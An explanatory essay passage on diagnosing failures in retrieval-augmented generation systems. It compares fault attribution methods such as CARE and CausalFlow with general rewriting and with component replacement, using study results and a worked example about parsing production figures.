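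Team boundaries may add to this bias. Suppose one team runs the chatbot and another prepares the documents. The chatbot team can change its prompt the same afternoon, but to get the parser repaired it has to ask colleagues who have their own deadlines. In the estimate above, the prompt change then takes much less effort for the team that chooses the fix, even if repairing the parser would bring the company more benefit for the effort.

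Accounts from industry suggest that document faults deserve more attention. Interviewees in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) said their information was scattered across systems and file formats and took substantial effort to prepare, and they recommended investing in data preparation. *Engineering RAG Systems for Real-World Applications* (2025) reports that noisy OCR text from farming and healthcare PDFs degraded the search index. The developers improved the text with other OCR tools and clean-up rules. Changing the language model would not have fixed it. But neither study measured how often teams blame the model for a fault in the documents, so the size of this bias is unknown.

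Before any retraining, *CARE* checks the model's instructions, its tools, the surrounding software and the judge that reported the failure. If the first fault lies outside the model, the case goes to the people who maintain the faulty component, even if the model also made a mistake later. Where possible, the system reruns the case, changing the model, the instructions or the tools one at a time. The researchers do not report how often the attribution is correct, and they acknowledge that attribution errors carry over into training.

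### When to skip the diagnosis

Diagnosis takes extra work, and sometimes a general repair works better. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a failed run by replacing it and checking whether the outcome changes, then repairs a step that made the difference. The paper compares this approach with two methods in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own work without locating the fault.

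| Task | Failures repaired after diagnosis | Best result without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems | 52.4% | 21.3% |
| Short Python programs | 41.2% | 80.3% |
| Hard questions that need web searches | 21.9% | 17.3% |
| Medical questions that need browsing | 44.5% | 6.7% |

Choosing the fix by diagnosis worked better than the alternative on three tasks and much worse on programming. But the researchers reran the repaired work only for programming. For the other three tasks, a model predicted whether the repair would succeed, so those success rates may be too high.

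On arithmetic, the agent had to write its work as separate, labelled steps to make diagnosis possible, and this lowered its accuracy from an ordinary agent's 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

Rewriting suits short programs because a new attempt takes little effort and a test shows at once whether it works. Questions about documents rarely come with such a test. If the evidence is missing, the model can rewrite its answer many times without getting closer to a correct one. Bonagiri and colleagues had their lowest repair rate on the hard web questions, where many failures came from retrieval gaps that could not be fixed by changing a single step.

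Replacing a weak component can also make detailed diagnosis unnecessary. When Murugaraj and colleagues switched from keyword search to embedding search, the number of cases needing repair fell from 16 to five, and all seven cases of irrelevant chunks disappeared. A developer who had tried both kinds of search at the start would not have had to classify those seven failures. Embedding search is weak on rare names and exact figures, so it won't always be the better choice, but trying two retrievers is often quicker than sorting hundreds of errors.

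Skipping diagnosis is easiest to justify when a fix removes whole stages. Suppose the maker of the Merrow publishes its production figures as a spreadsheet with named columns. A system that reads the spreadsheet directly doesn't have to parse a web page or ask a model to extract the number. If a classifier gives a 60% chance that the parser caused an error and a 35% chance that extraction did, repairing the parser has a 60% chance of addressing the cause. Switching to the spreadsheet has a 95% chance, and the team doesn't need to know which of the two stages was at fault.

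The replacement may introduce its own errors. A model that reads screenshots instead of parsed text avoids parser errors, for example, but has more chances to misread a table. A system can also decline a whole class of questions, as Google did with some AI Overviews in 2024. That prevents errors from every stage, but users also lose the correct answers.
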